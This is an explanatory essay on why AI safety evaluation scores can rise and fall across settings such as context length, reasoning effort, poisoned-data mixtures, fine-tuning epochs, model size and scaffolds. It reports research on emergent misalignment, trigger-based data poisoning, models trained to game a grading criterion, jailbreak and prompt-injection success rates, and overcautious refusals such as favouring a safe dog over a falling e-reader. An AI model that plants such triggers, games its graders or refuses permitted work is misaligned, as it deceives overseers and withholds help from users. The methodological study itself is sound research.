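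A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean better safety either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals at long context lengths, and Grok also refused some benign tasks. In a small share of refusals, the agent had already called a tool before refusing. The team also could not distinguish the models' own refusals from those caused by filters that the companies providing access may have applied.

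### Length, relevance and position

The effect of padding a prompt depends on the type of text added and where it is placed. In tests on GPT-4.1-nano, Hadeliya and colleagues got the highest harm scores with unrelated fiction, followed by related encyclopedia articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Padding did less damage before the task than after it in both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok. The team suggests that models struggle when a long stretch of text separates an instruction from the point where they must act on it. A result for "100,000 tokens of context" therefore applies only to the type and position of padding tested.

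In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from relevance in ordinary question answering and writing tasks. Their benchmark pairs unsafe instructions with web documents on the same subject. For the length test, they took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words, cut each document into 100-word paragraphs, and had GPT-4o mini rate each paragraph's relevance. They built shorter contexts from the most relevant paragraphs and tested two Llama 3.1 models and two GPT-4o models, all at temperature 0.

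The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew. In the GPT-4o models, safety dropped sharply between no context and 500 words, then changed little, which suggests that the presence of relevant text matters more than its length. For these models, a grid starting at 500 words would show almost no effect of context. Comparing only no context with 8,000 words would show a large effect, which evaluators would probably attribute to length.

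A separate test on 400 cases supports this reading. Lu and colleagues compared no context, random words, an unrelated document and the original relevant document, with the last three equal in length. All four models were least safe with the relevant document. Random words and unrelated documents gave similar results. The kind of text mattered less for the Llama models, which fits their steadier response to length.

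The length test doesn't fully isolate length, because the most relevant paragraphs go in first. A longer context therefore contains more relevant text but is less relevant on average. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these curves. With 200 cases, the uncertainty in a single safety rate can reach seven percentage points either way, so a small reversal could go unnoticed.

Part of the drop in the benchmark's main results comes from the scoring rule. Lu and colleagues ran each long-context case twice, with the instruction before and after the document, and counted it as safe only if both responses were safe. Without a document, they needed only one safe response. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 89.9% without documents and 77.7% with them. If documents had no effect and the two responses were independent, the stricter rule alone would lower its score to 80.8%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.2%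 to 13.4%, far below the 55% expected under the same assumptions.

LongSafety also covers a much narrower range of lengths than the agent tests. Eight thousand words is roughly 11,000 tokens, about where GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate started to climb quickly. LongSafety's steady and flat curves therefore don't conflict with a reversal at hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Cutting reasoning short

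Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often expect those steps to help a model recognize a harmful request. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by cutting reasoning short. They used four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3, Olmo 3, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS. For each prompt, they generated eight reasoning traces, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its natural length, and sampled eight final answers at every cut.

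Ri and colleagues measure disagreement among the eight answers as the average of 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that are refusals. The measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Deciding by coin flip would give an average of 0.875. In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and it fell further as more of the reasoning remained. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning.

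Ruling out a reversal requires the refusal rate at each cut, because the disagreement measure alone can miss one. If a model always refused when cut at 20% and always complied when allowed to finish, disagreement would be zero at both points even though every outcome had changed.

Other experiments in the paper do support the conclusion. The team looked for places where the reasoning switched between leaning toward refusal and toward compliance, and sampled 100 answers from before and after each switch. Depending on the model, 71–92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer. A simple classifier could also predict the final outcome from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88%.

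Ri and colleagues compared full reasoning with none, sampling 32 answers per prompt in each condition. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign. When outcomes changed, Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. In each model, reasoning therefore tended to reduce either harmful help or over-refusal while increasing the other. None of the shortened reasoning traces is below 20% of the full length, so if reasoning has most of its effect within the first fifth, they would not show how the refusal rate changes there.

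### Effort settings

Many commercial models let the user choose a level of reasoning effort instead of an exact length. In February 2026, researchers working with long inputs found that refusal improved steadily as effort increased. Results for another kind of safety-related decision are less consistent.

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a form of excessive caution. Each of their 285 prompts describes a minor event involving a person or animal at little risk and an object that will soon be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimeters of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must decide which to deal with first. Four human raters chose the object every time, but models often chose the dog. This behavior is closer to over-refusal than to harmful help, so the results may not carry over to dangerous requests.

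The team sampled four answers per prompt at every available effort level. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with the reported percentages converted to counts.

| Effort | Overcautious answers (of 1,140) | Prompts with at least one (of 285) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 354 | 99 |
| Low | 73 | 38 |
| Medium | 42 | 29 |
| High | 28 | 21 |
| Extra high | 36 | 31 |
| Maximum | 29 | 22 |

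The drop from no effort to low effort is far too large to be noise. It is much larger in the first column than in the second, for the same reason that one-shot and worst-of-many rates diverge under temperature. On the affected prompts, the model made the overcautious choice almost every time without reasoning, but only about half the time with a little reasoning.

The bump at extra-high effort is much weaker evidence. It is only ten prompts, or eight answers, and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for it. If the two sets of prompts were independent, a difference of ten prompts would be about 1.5 standard errors. The comparison could be more precise than that because both levels use the same prompts, or less precise because the prompts are variations on only 34 scenes.

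MiniMax M3's overcautious share rose by a similarly small amount, from 44.2% of answers with reasoning disabled to 46.3% at low effort, then fell to 5.1% when the model set its own amount of reasoning. In GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3, the share fell at every step. Li and colleagues correctly report no universal monotonic effect in the measured rates, but neither of the two small increases clearly exceeds sampling error. An evaluator who tested only MiniMax's two lowest settings would have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

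Changing the prompts can reverse the effect of turning on reasoning. Across the full benchmark, turning on reasoning in Qwen3.5-27B reduced overcautious answers from 46.8% to 27.5%. The team then chose eight scenes in which such answers were especially common and asked the model to assess both risks before deciding. Among conversations where it correctly judged the person or animal to be at less risk, turning on reasoning raised the overcautious share from 22.6% (14 conversations) to 57.8% (37 conversations), although these conversations all come from the same eight scenes.

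Li and colleagues also cut reasoning short on these scenes, using 32 traces per model. Qwen3.5-27B made the overcautious choice 65.6% of the time when it finished its reasoning, but 28.1–37.5% of the time when it had to answer after 64, 128 or 256 tokens. All three differences exceed their 95% intervals. Later reasoning can therefore change a decision, although the refusal experiments by Ri and colleagues might suggest otherwise. A likely reason is that the model's reasoning often introduced a general rule that living beings come before property. Inserting a sentence with that rule into otherwise identical reasoning raised the rate of overcautious choices by 28 percentage points compared with inserting a neutral sentence.

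The curve for the 9-billion-parameter version fell from 40.6% after 64 tokens to 28.1% after 128 and 25.0% after 256, then rose back to 40.6% with its full reasoning. The dip amounts to five answers out of 32, which is too few to establish a reversal.

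## Training experiments: data mixtures, fine-tuning settings and model size

An evaluator can change temperature or steering strength in a finished model, so adding a point to the response curve only requires generating more responses. When the variable is part of training, such as the share of bad examples in the data, each new value requires training another model. Results also vary with the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples, so a reliable measurement takes several models per value. Sweeps over training variables are therefore often coarse. Most of the experiments below use fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset.

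### Mixing bad examples with good ones

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether mixing in good data prevents this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with 0% to 100% insecure code. They trained three models per mixture, and six for some results at 20%, 50% and 90%. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 100 times, with and without a coding system prompt. The system prompt told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, which made the question look more like the training data.

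| Test condition | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the average rate barely changes with the share of insecure code, and the models look safe. With the prompt, the average rises steadily, although GPT-4o's rate at 20% insecure code is already nine-tenths of its rate at 90%. The average also rose in DeepSeek-V3.1, both with insecure code and with bad security advice.

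On some individual questions, the misalignment rate peaks at an intermediate share of insecure code and then falls, even though the average over all eight questions keeps rising. In one of these questions, the user offers to grant the model a single wish. A developer who reduced the share of insecure code could therefore lower the average rate while raising the rate on a particular question. On other questions, misalignment appears abruptly past some threshold.

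Dubiński and colleagues rule out noise because the 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough don't overlap. That is good evidence for any one question chosen in advance, but testing eight questions on two models gives several chances for a fluke, and the intervals rest on at most six models per mixture. The cause of the falls is unknown, but it may be that models trained mostly on code sometimes answer with code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, where the grader didn't count code as misaligned, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) suggest that such answers partly explain why training on insecure code produced lower misalignment scores than training on bad advice.

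That study found a threshold instead of a peak. Each dataset had 6,000 examples, with correct and incorrect answers from the same field. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and at 75% for code. But an internal feature that the researchers link to a "toxic persona" was already more active at 5%, where the misalignment score was still 0%. A score that stays at 0% therefore doesn't show that the training had no effect. The threshold may also depend on the test prompt, since Dubiński and colleagues found a lot of misalignment at 20% insecure code once they added the coding prompt.

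### When dilution strengthens the effect

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data strengthened the effect of bad data, although one would normally expect clean data to weaken it.

Their main experiment used a harmless trait, answering in German. They instructed a copy of Qwen3 8B to respond in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These lists were the "poisoned" examples, although they contained no German words. The same model without the instruction wrote the clean lists, for users with other names or none. The team then fine-tuned new copies on mixtures of poisoned and clean lists and asked them ten everyday questions, five times each, with Michael as the user.

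With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers was 0% when all the data was clean, 58.7% when 30% was poisoned, and 0% when all of it was poisoned. An evaluator who trained one model on each pure dataset would conclude that both are harmless.

The peak is real, but its height and position are uncertain. In a second set of runs on newly generated data, the average rate over three runs was only 36.7% with the 30% mixture and peaked at 46.0% with the 35% mixture. Teachers told to answer in Spanish or French produced a curve of the same shape, with lower peaks of 27.3% and 32.7% respectively.

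In another version, the team kept the number of poisoned examples at 5,000 and added clean ones. The share of German answers rose from 0% with no clean examples to 72.0% with 100,000. Adding data also adds training steps, but training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps still gave 0%.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the data can't show which of them goes with the trait. Training tends to attach the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In their regression model, the share of the trait that appears in conversation is

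L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the name, with a much smaller than c.

If the total is fixed, raising n_p shrinks the first fraction but enlarges the second, so L peaks in between. When a is negligible, the peak lies at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% for q = 1 and 33% for q = 0.25. The formula explains why there is a peak better than it predicts the peak's location. The clean and poisoned lists match closely, which suggests a peak near 50%, but the measured peaks are at 30% and 35%.

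A second experiment tested a safety-relevant trait. Its poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criterion under a system prompt that asked it to. Developers use such "inoculation prompts" to tie bad behavior to an instruction, so that the behavior doesn't appear when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were normal answers under a normal assistant prompt. The team built 17 training sets of 970 examples each, trained three models on each set, and asked the models unrelated questions.

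| Model | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.3% |
| 20% poisoned | 15.7% |
| 27% poisoned | 15.7% |
| 100% poisoned | 6.7% |

Under the assistant prompt, every run stayed between 3.2% and 5.9%. An auditor who trained a model only on the suspect data would therefore find little wrong, even when testing under the inoculation prompt. For each run, the team chose the worst of five checkpoints and then sampled new answers from it, which removes much of the upward bias from selecting the highest score. Some bias may remain, since models trained only on clean data scored 5.4%.

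The position of the peak varies a lot between experiments. In one, training on archaic bird names made Qwen3 8B answer general questions as if it lived in the 19th century. The rate of such answers was between 39.4% and 61.2% when 2–15% of the data was poisoned, and at most 4.9% when 60% or more was. These rates are probably too high because the judge model was lenient. A grid of 0%, 60% and 100% would have missed the effect. Dataset size also matters. With 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers from Google's Gemma 3 4B rose and then fell as the poisoned share increased. With 100,000, the rate reached 74.0% even when all the examples were poisoned, though that was a single run.

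Apart from a small image classifier, the team fine-tuned only two small open models, on poisoned data they had built themselves. In almost every case they used LoRA, which trains small add-on weights, and they did not test pretraining. The results show that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in commercial training.

### Epochs and seeds

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. Findings conflict on whether longer training makes this worse. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites one earlier paper in which harmfulness fell slightly between one epoch (a full pass through the data) and five, and another in which it generally rose.

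The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two public instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds each. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each of 150 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, fulfilled. This share rose or leveled off as training continued.

A small reversal appeared when the Llama model trained on its own answers to the Dolly questions. Harmfulness fell after one epoch, then ended slightly above its starting level. Testing only after the first epoch would suggest that this kind of training improves safety.

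The seed alone could change the result considerably. After four epochs on Dolly, five Llama models that differed only in their seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. With 440 answers per model, sampling error would typically produce a range of no more than about five points, so the models themselves probably differed. This matters most for settings that need a new training run for each value, because with one run per value, seeds alone could cause a reversal of a few points.

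The same group's next study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), reached a different conclusion about epochs. The group fine-tuned four models on five datasets with four LoRA configurations and tested a checkpoint after each of five epochs on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmfulness, as judged by Llama Guard 3, generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. The last checkpoint was usually the most accurate on the training task, so a developer would be most likely to deploy it. Testing only that checkpoint would miss the more harmful models that a shorter run could produce.

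Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from what they measured. The first counted fulfilled requests, using a judge released with the SORRY-Bench benchmark. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both that judge and Llama Guard to the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fulfillment often rose between the first and fifth epochs while Llama Guard's harmfulness rate fell. Whether the curve rises or falls across the same checkpoints can therefore depend on the judge.

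The amount of training also differed. The later study's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times the earlier study's, and its batch size was usually a quarter as large, so it made more updates per epoch. The earlier runs may have ended before harmfulness began to fall. Neither study varied the learning rate, so neither can show how it affects safety.

### Does matching on capability help?

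Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose fine-tuning settings by how well the model performs its task. This gives a principled way to pick one checkpoint per method, but the safety results still differ. The table shows the harmfulness rate, as measured by Llama Guard, of the most accurate ordinary LoRA checkpoint on each task.

| Fine-tuning task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
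|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The two highest rates are misleading because Llama Guard labeled many one-letter replies unsafe. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter often answered safety prompts the same way. A model could be accurate on the task and still unable to hold a conversation, so the researchers recommend always measuring perplexity, which tends to be high for incoherent text, alongside safety.

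Results also depended on the benchmark. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was clearly less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent prompts. Matching on capability can't resolve that difference, because both results come from the same checkpoints.

### Training loss and misalignment

The relation looks more regular when plotted against training loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts its training examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on narrow sets of bad data. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuations.

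The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules to look for exceptions, meaning pairs of runs in which the one with the lower loss was also better aligned. The table shows the largest alignment gap in such a pair, in points on a 100-point scale, for different numbers of test questions about harmful behavior.

| Questions | Gap in "aligned" score | Gap in "harmless" score |
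|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 320 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The large exceptions mostly disappear when the test includes more questions. On the 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, the gaps were 16 and 17 points. The models answered each question 100 times in all these tests, so repeating questions does not make up for having too few. A dip in a training curve measured on 24 questions, and especially on eight, could easily result from the evaluators' choice of questions.

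Misalignment can have a regular relation with loss and still vary non-monotonically with a training setting such as the learning rate. A model barely learns its training data when the learning rate is very low, and training becomes unstable when it is very high, so loss is lowest somewhere in between. If misalignment increases as loss falls, it should rise and then fall as the learning rate increases, and a grid with only very low and very high rates would miss the most misaligned models.

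### Model size

The best-known reversals with model size come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. It awarded prizes to eleven tasks. In one, the model had to repeat a sentence without correcting its typo, and larger models failed more often.

The models in the contest results had up to 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended the range with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times as much training compute. Performance fell and then recovered on six of the eleven tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. The earlier downward trends were accurate within the range tested, but many didn't continue beyond it.

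Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. In this explanation, small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so they perform at about chance. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and score worse, while large models can ignore it and do the real task. They didn't test this explanation. They had only four model sizes, roughly eightfold apart, so the true low points could be at sizes well away from those with the lowest measured scores. On several of the six tasks, the largest model was still no better than the smallest.

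The shape also depended on the prompt. Adding one solved example turned the four remaining downward trends into U-shaped or flat curves. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, one task's curve became an inverted U, with a slight drop at the largest model size.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the organizers' later paper, describes a more worrying reversal. One task tested prompt injection, in which the text a model is processing contains instructions it should ignore. Performance improved with scale at first and then got worse. An evaluator who had only the smaller models would have concluded that scale was solving the problem. Within the PaLM family, performance on this task only declined, which is what a sweep would show if it started past the peak. The paper also includes an example of GPT-4, released after the contest, correcting a typo that it should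 have repeated. All these models are now old, so the results are useful mainly as a warning about extrapolation.

### What saved checkpoints can replace

A sweep over model size takes the most compute because each point requires training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning takes much less, but the misalignment experiment on inoculation prompts still required 51 runs for 17 mixtures.

Saved checkpoints reduce the number of training runs needed when the control variable is the amount of training. Fraser and colleagues got 150 checkpoints from 30 runs. McKenzie and colleagues also tested a model of fixed size at different points in its pretraining, from 33.6 million to 400 billion tokens. Checkpoints can also reveal side effects of longer training. When Wang and colleagues, in the persona study, used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers, later checkpoints were more misaligned but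 also less coherent, so the team reported the latest checkpoint that stayed within set limits on incoherence.

A checkpoint isn't always equivalent to a shorter run. Many training schedules reduce the learning rate toward zero by the planned end, so a model saved halfway through lacks the small final updates it would have received in a run planned to stop there. Checkpoints from one run also share a seed, so evaluating 20 of them doesn't measure how much the result would vary with another seed.

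Checkpoints from one run also cannot replace separate runs with different data mixtures, learning rates or model sizes. Clarke and colleagues demonstrated this with 13 runs, each with a different share of poisoned examples. Each run passed once through a million examples at a constant learning rate, and they plotted 319 checkpoints. German answers were most common when about 2% to 50% of the examples were poisoned. In the run with only poisoned examples, they made up no more than 2% of answers at any checkpoint, so saving checkpoints more often in that run would not have revealed the peak.

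## How published evaluations choose and report their settings

Readers can see a reversal only if a study measures enough settings and reports the result for each one. Many evaluations test a single setting or condense a sweep into one or two numbers. Five practices are common: reporting one default setting, comparing only the lowest and highest settings, reporting only the best setting, averaging over prompts, and summarizing a sweep with a single trend coefficient.

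Each can hide a large peak. In the worked example of compliance and coherence, the harmful-response rate was 1.8% at both ends of the range of steering strengths and 78% in the middle.

| Convention | What it would report for this curve |
|---|---|
| One default setting (strength 0) | 1.8% |
| Lowest against highest | No change |
| Only the best (safest) setting | 1.8% |
| Average over prompts | No change, if other prompts have the opposite curve |
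| Single trend coefficient | A slope of zero, because the curve is symmetric |

### Default settings

Readers can't tell from a score at one setting whether it lies on a plateau, near a peak or in a dip. "Default" also means different values in different studies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran two models at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the program Ollama, and a third at 0.6. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used 0 for every model that accepts a temperature. These choices are all reasonable, but the scores come from different points on the response curve.

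Defaults can also change without the evaluator noticing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) corrects an error of this kind in earlier system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, had labeled some runs "without thinking", meaning the model answered without reasoning first. But Anthropic's interface had begun to turn thinking on whenever the user left that setting blank, so the earlier cards reported those results under the wrong label. Evaluators can avoid this by setting every parameter explicitly and checking which values the system used.

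### Endpoints and best settings

Comparing the lowest setting with the highest measures only the net change, so a rise and a fall between them cancel out. This comparison would have missed the peak that Cao and colleagues found in their steering experiment.

Reporting only the best setting hides how much the result depends on that choice. Suppose one safeguard leaves harmful-response rates of 8%, 5% and 7% at three strengths, and another leaves 40%, 5% and 45%. An evaluation could truthfully report 5% for either one, although the second safeguard fails if a developer sets it slightly wrong. The best result also tends to overstate how well a safeguard works, since it is partly due to luck.

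This convention is easier to defend in research on attacks, because an attacker can choose the most effective setting. The highest success rate on the grid is therefore relevant, provided that it holds up on new prompts. If it comes from the edge of the grid, settings beyond the grid may be even more effective. Readers can tell whether the best setting was at the edge only when a paper lists every setting tried, as Bonás and colleagues did.

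### Averages over prompts

The average harmful-response rate across a benchmark can stay the same at every setting even when the rate on each prompt changes a lot. The table shows invented rates for two groups of prompts at three settings.

| Prompts | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Group B | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Average, half from each group | 30% | 30% | 30% |
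| Average, 70% from group A | 22% | 42% | 22% |
| Average, 30% from group A | 38% | 18% | 38% |

With groups of equal size, the average stays at 30% throughout. A finer grid between settings 1 and 3 might not help, because the two curves can cancel at every value. More responses per prompt don't help either, since they only make the 30% estimate more precise.

The last two rows show that the average curve depends on the mix of prompts. With different mixes, the same model can appear to have a dangerous middle setting, a safe middle setting or no response to the setting. Someone whose requests all resemble group A faces a 60% rate at setting 2 whatever the mix. In real data, Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment peaked on some questions while the average kept rising.

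Averaging over models creates the same problem. Gringras tested six models with and without scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine its outputs. One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part in a separate call, and combine the answers in a final call. On a test of sycophancy, which measures whether a model resists agreeing with the user's stated opinion, map-reduce changed the models' average score by only 0.4 percentage points. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower under map-reduce, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

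Averaging over benchmarks then hid much of Llama 4's change. Its overall safety score rose by only 0.9 points under map-reduce, but given the number of questions in each benchmark, its scores on the other three must have fallen by about 3 points on average.

### A trend across four scaffolds

Gringras also tested whether safety declines as scaffolds become more complex. The study ordered four configurations: calling the model directly, letting it use simple tools (ReAct), having a second copy criticize its answer (multi-agent), and using map-reduce. The pooled scores cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether the model refuses the right requests.

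| Configuration | Responses scored as safe | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.1 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −6.4 points |

Nearly all of the decline in safety comes at the last step in complexity, and Gringras concludes that the pattern looks more like a threshold than a gradual decline. The study's equivalence tests support this conclusion, with the pooled effects of ReAct and multi-agent falling within two points of zero. Reported alone, the trend test (z = −14.88, p < 10⁻⁴⁹) would suggest that each increase in complexity makes models less safe.

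A straight line through the four rates falls by 2.2 points per step. That slope would be exactly the same if the two middle rates were 85.1% and 85.0%, which would make the curve rise by nine points before it fell, or if they were 65.1% and 65.0%. With four equally spaced settings and fixed endpoints, the slope depends only on the difference between the middle two rates, not on their level. A very small p-value shows that the data are unlikely under a flat trend, but it doesn't show that the curve is monotonic. (Evaluators need other tests for that.)

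The result also depends on the order of the configurations, since complexity has no natural unit. If map-reduce came second instead of fourth, the same four rates would give a positive slope of 0.4 points per step.

Even the drop at the last step may not reflect a change in the models' safety. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually removed the answer options when it split a question up. Gringras found option markers in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step. Among the calls that answered the parts, at most five inputs at any position had them. So those calls often answered an open-ended question, and the final call had to turn their answers back into a choice.

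In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same items in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The open-ended versions scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 4.8 higher on bias. These gaps partly reflect different scoring methods, because a model judged the open-ended answers and a program extracted the multiple-choice ones. The gaps confirm that format matters, but they go in the opposite direction from the drop, so they don't directly explain it. More likely, information gets lost when the scaffold switches formats partway through. Another scaffold, which gave three calls the full question and combined their answers, barely changed the scores. It produced 772 safe multiple-choice answers out of 1,100, the same as direct calls, and 837 safe open-ended answers, compared with 843 for direct calls.

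### Settings missing from research on attacks

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report that most papers on jailbreaks neither fix nor state the target model's temperature. In their own experiments with four attacks and five models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed attack success by up to 18 percentage points, but in no consistent direction, and different attacks peaked at different temperatures. They conclude that researchers don't need to report the temperature, because the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

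That conclusion holds only for readers who care about rankings. A developer who wants to know whether attacks succeed less than 20% of the time can't ignore a difference of 18 points. Attacks that peak at different temperatures would also produce no consistent direction, so the lack of one doesn't rule out reversals. It isn't good evidence for them either, because the evaluation set had only ten prompts.

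The judge model's temperature mattered more. Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge called it harmful in every one of a fixed number of repeated checks. With ten checks, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the measured success of one attack from 86% to 32%. (They describe the effect of judge temperature as inflation in their introduction, but their detailed results show decreases.) Requiring every check to agree magnifies small amounts of randomness. If a judge flags a response as harmful 90% of the time, it will flag that response in all ten independent checks only 35% of the time. Two papers can therefore report very different success rates for the same attack because they used different judge temperatures, which papers rarely state.

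The number of attempts can matter just as much. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. When the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses and the story attack only one, rewriting led by 32 points on one model. When both could draw at most five, rewriting trailed by 50. The change also reduced the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack, so the response limit may not explain the whole difference. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving attacks the same response limit.

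### What one system card discloses

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states which model version each test used, whether a system prompt was present and, for many tests, the number of attempts. The rules for thinking vary between tests. Fable 5.1 always thinks before answering, so the last column matters for the older models in the comparisons, some of which can run with or without thinking.

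| Safety test | Attempts | Thinking, for models that allow both settings |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful or harmless requests | Not stated | On and off combined |
| Social bias questions | Not stated | Off |
| Malicious coding requests | 10 per prompt | Not stated |
| Malicious computer use | Not stated | On and off averaged |
| Simulated influence campaigns | 8 per difficulty level | Not stated |
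| Known prompt-injection attacks | Results for 1, 10 and 15 | On |
| Adaptive prompt injection in coding | 200 per scenario | On and off reported separately |

None of these descriptions gives a temperature or an effort level, although users of the earlier Fable 5 could choose how much effort the model put into thinking. The descriptions of the long-conversation tests also omit the number of turns and the context length. Anthropic largely refers readers to the earlier system card for Claude Opus 5 for the method behind its harmful-request tests, and that card may state some of these settings.

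Averaging results with thinking on and off can make a comparison impossible to interpret. On malicious computer use, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of requests with thinking on. The figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, 93.75% and 84.68%, average both settings. If the settings have equal weight, Opus 5 must have refused at least 87.5% with thinking on, because its rate with thinking off can't exceed 100%. Its refusal rate is therefore higher than Mythos 5.1's under the same setting. Sonnet 5's rate with thinking on could be anywhere from 69% to 100%, so its ranking against Mythos 5.1 is unknown.

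The coding tests show why separate results are useful. Without extra defenses, prompt injection succeeded less often against Opus 5 with thinking (2.68% of attempts) than without it (3.61%), but more often against Sonnet 5 with thinking (0.3%) than without it (0.15%). The Sonnet 5 difference may be chance, since it is only about 12 successes in 8,000 attempts and those successes came from a few scenarios. Still, the results don't support the assumption that thinking affects every model's safety in the same direction.

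Anthropic ran simulated influence campaigns at three difficulty levels but reported the median score only for the highest. This makes sense for a test of maximum capability, but readers can't tell whether the model did better or worse on smaller campaigns, which could also be useful to an attacker.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale, which is another control variable.

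The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that developers document their sampling settings. Readers would then know which settings produced a score, but documentation alone wouldn't tell them what the scores are at nearby settings.

### When one setting is enough

The strongest practical argument for these conventions is that testing more settings takes much more work. Gringras collected 62,808 responses for the main study. Repeating it at five temperatures would take 314,040 responses, and testing each temperature at five effort levels would take about 1.6 million. Human testing is even harder to repeat. One outside company spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, so testing five settings as thoroughly would take about 370 hours. Evaluators with a limited budget may learn more from new prompts or attacks than from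 another temperature.

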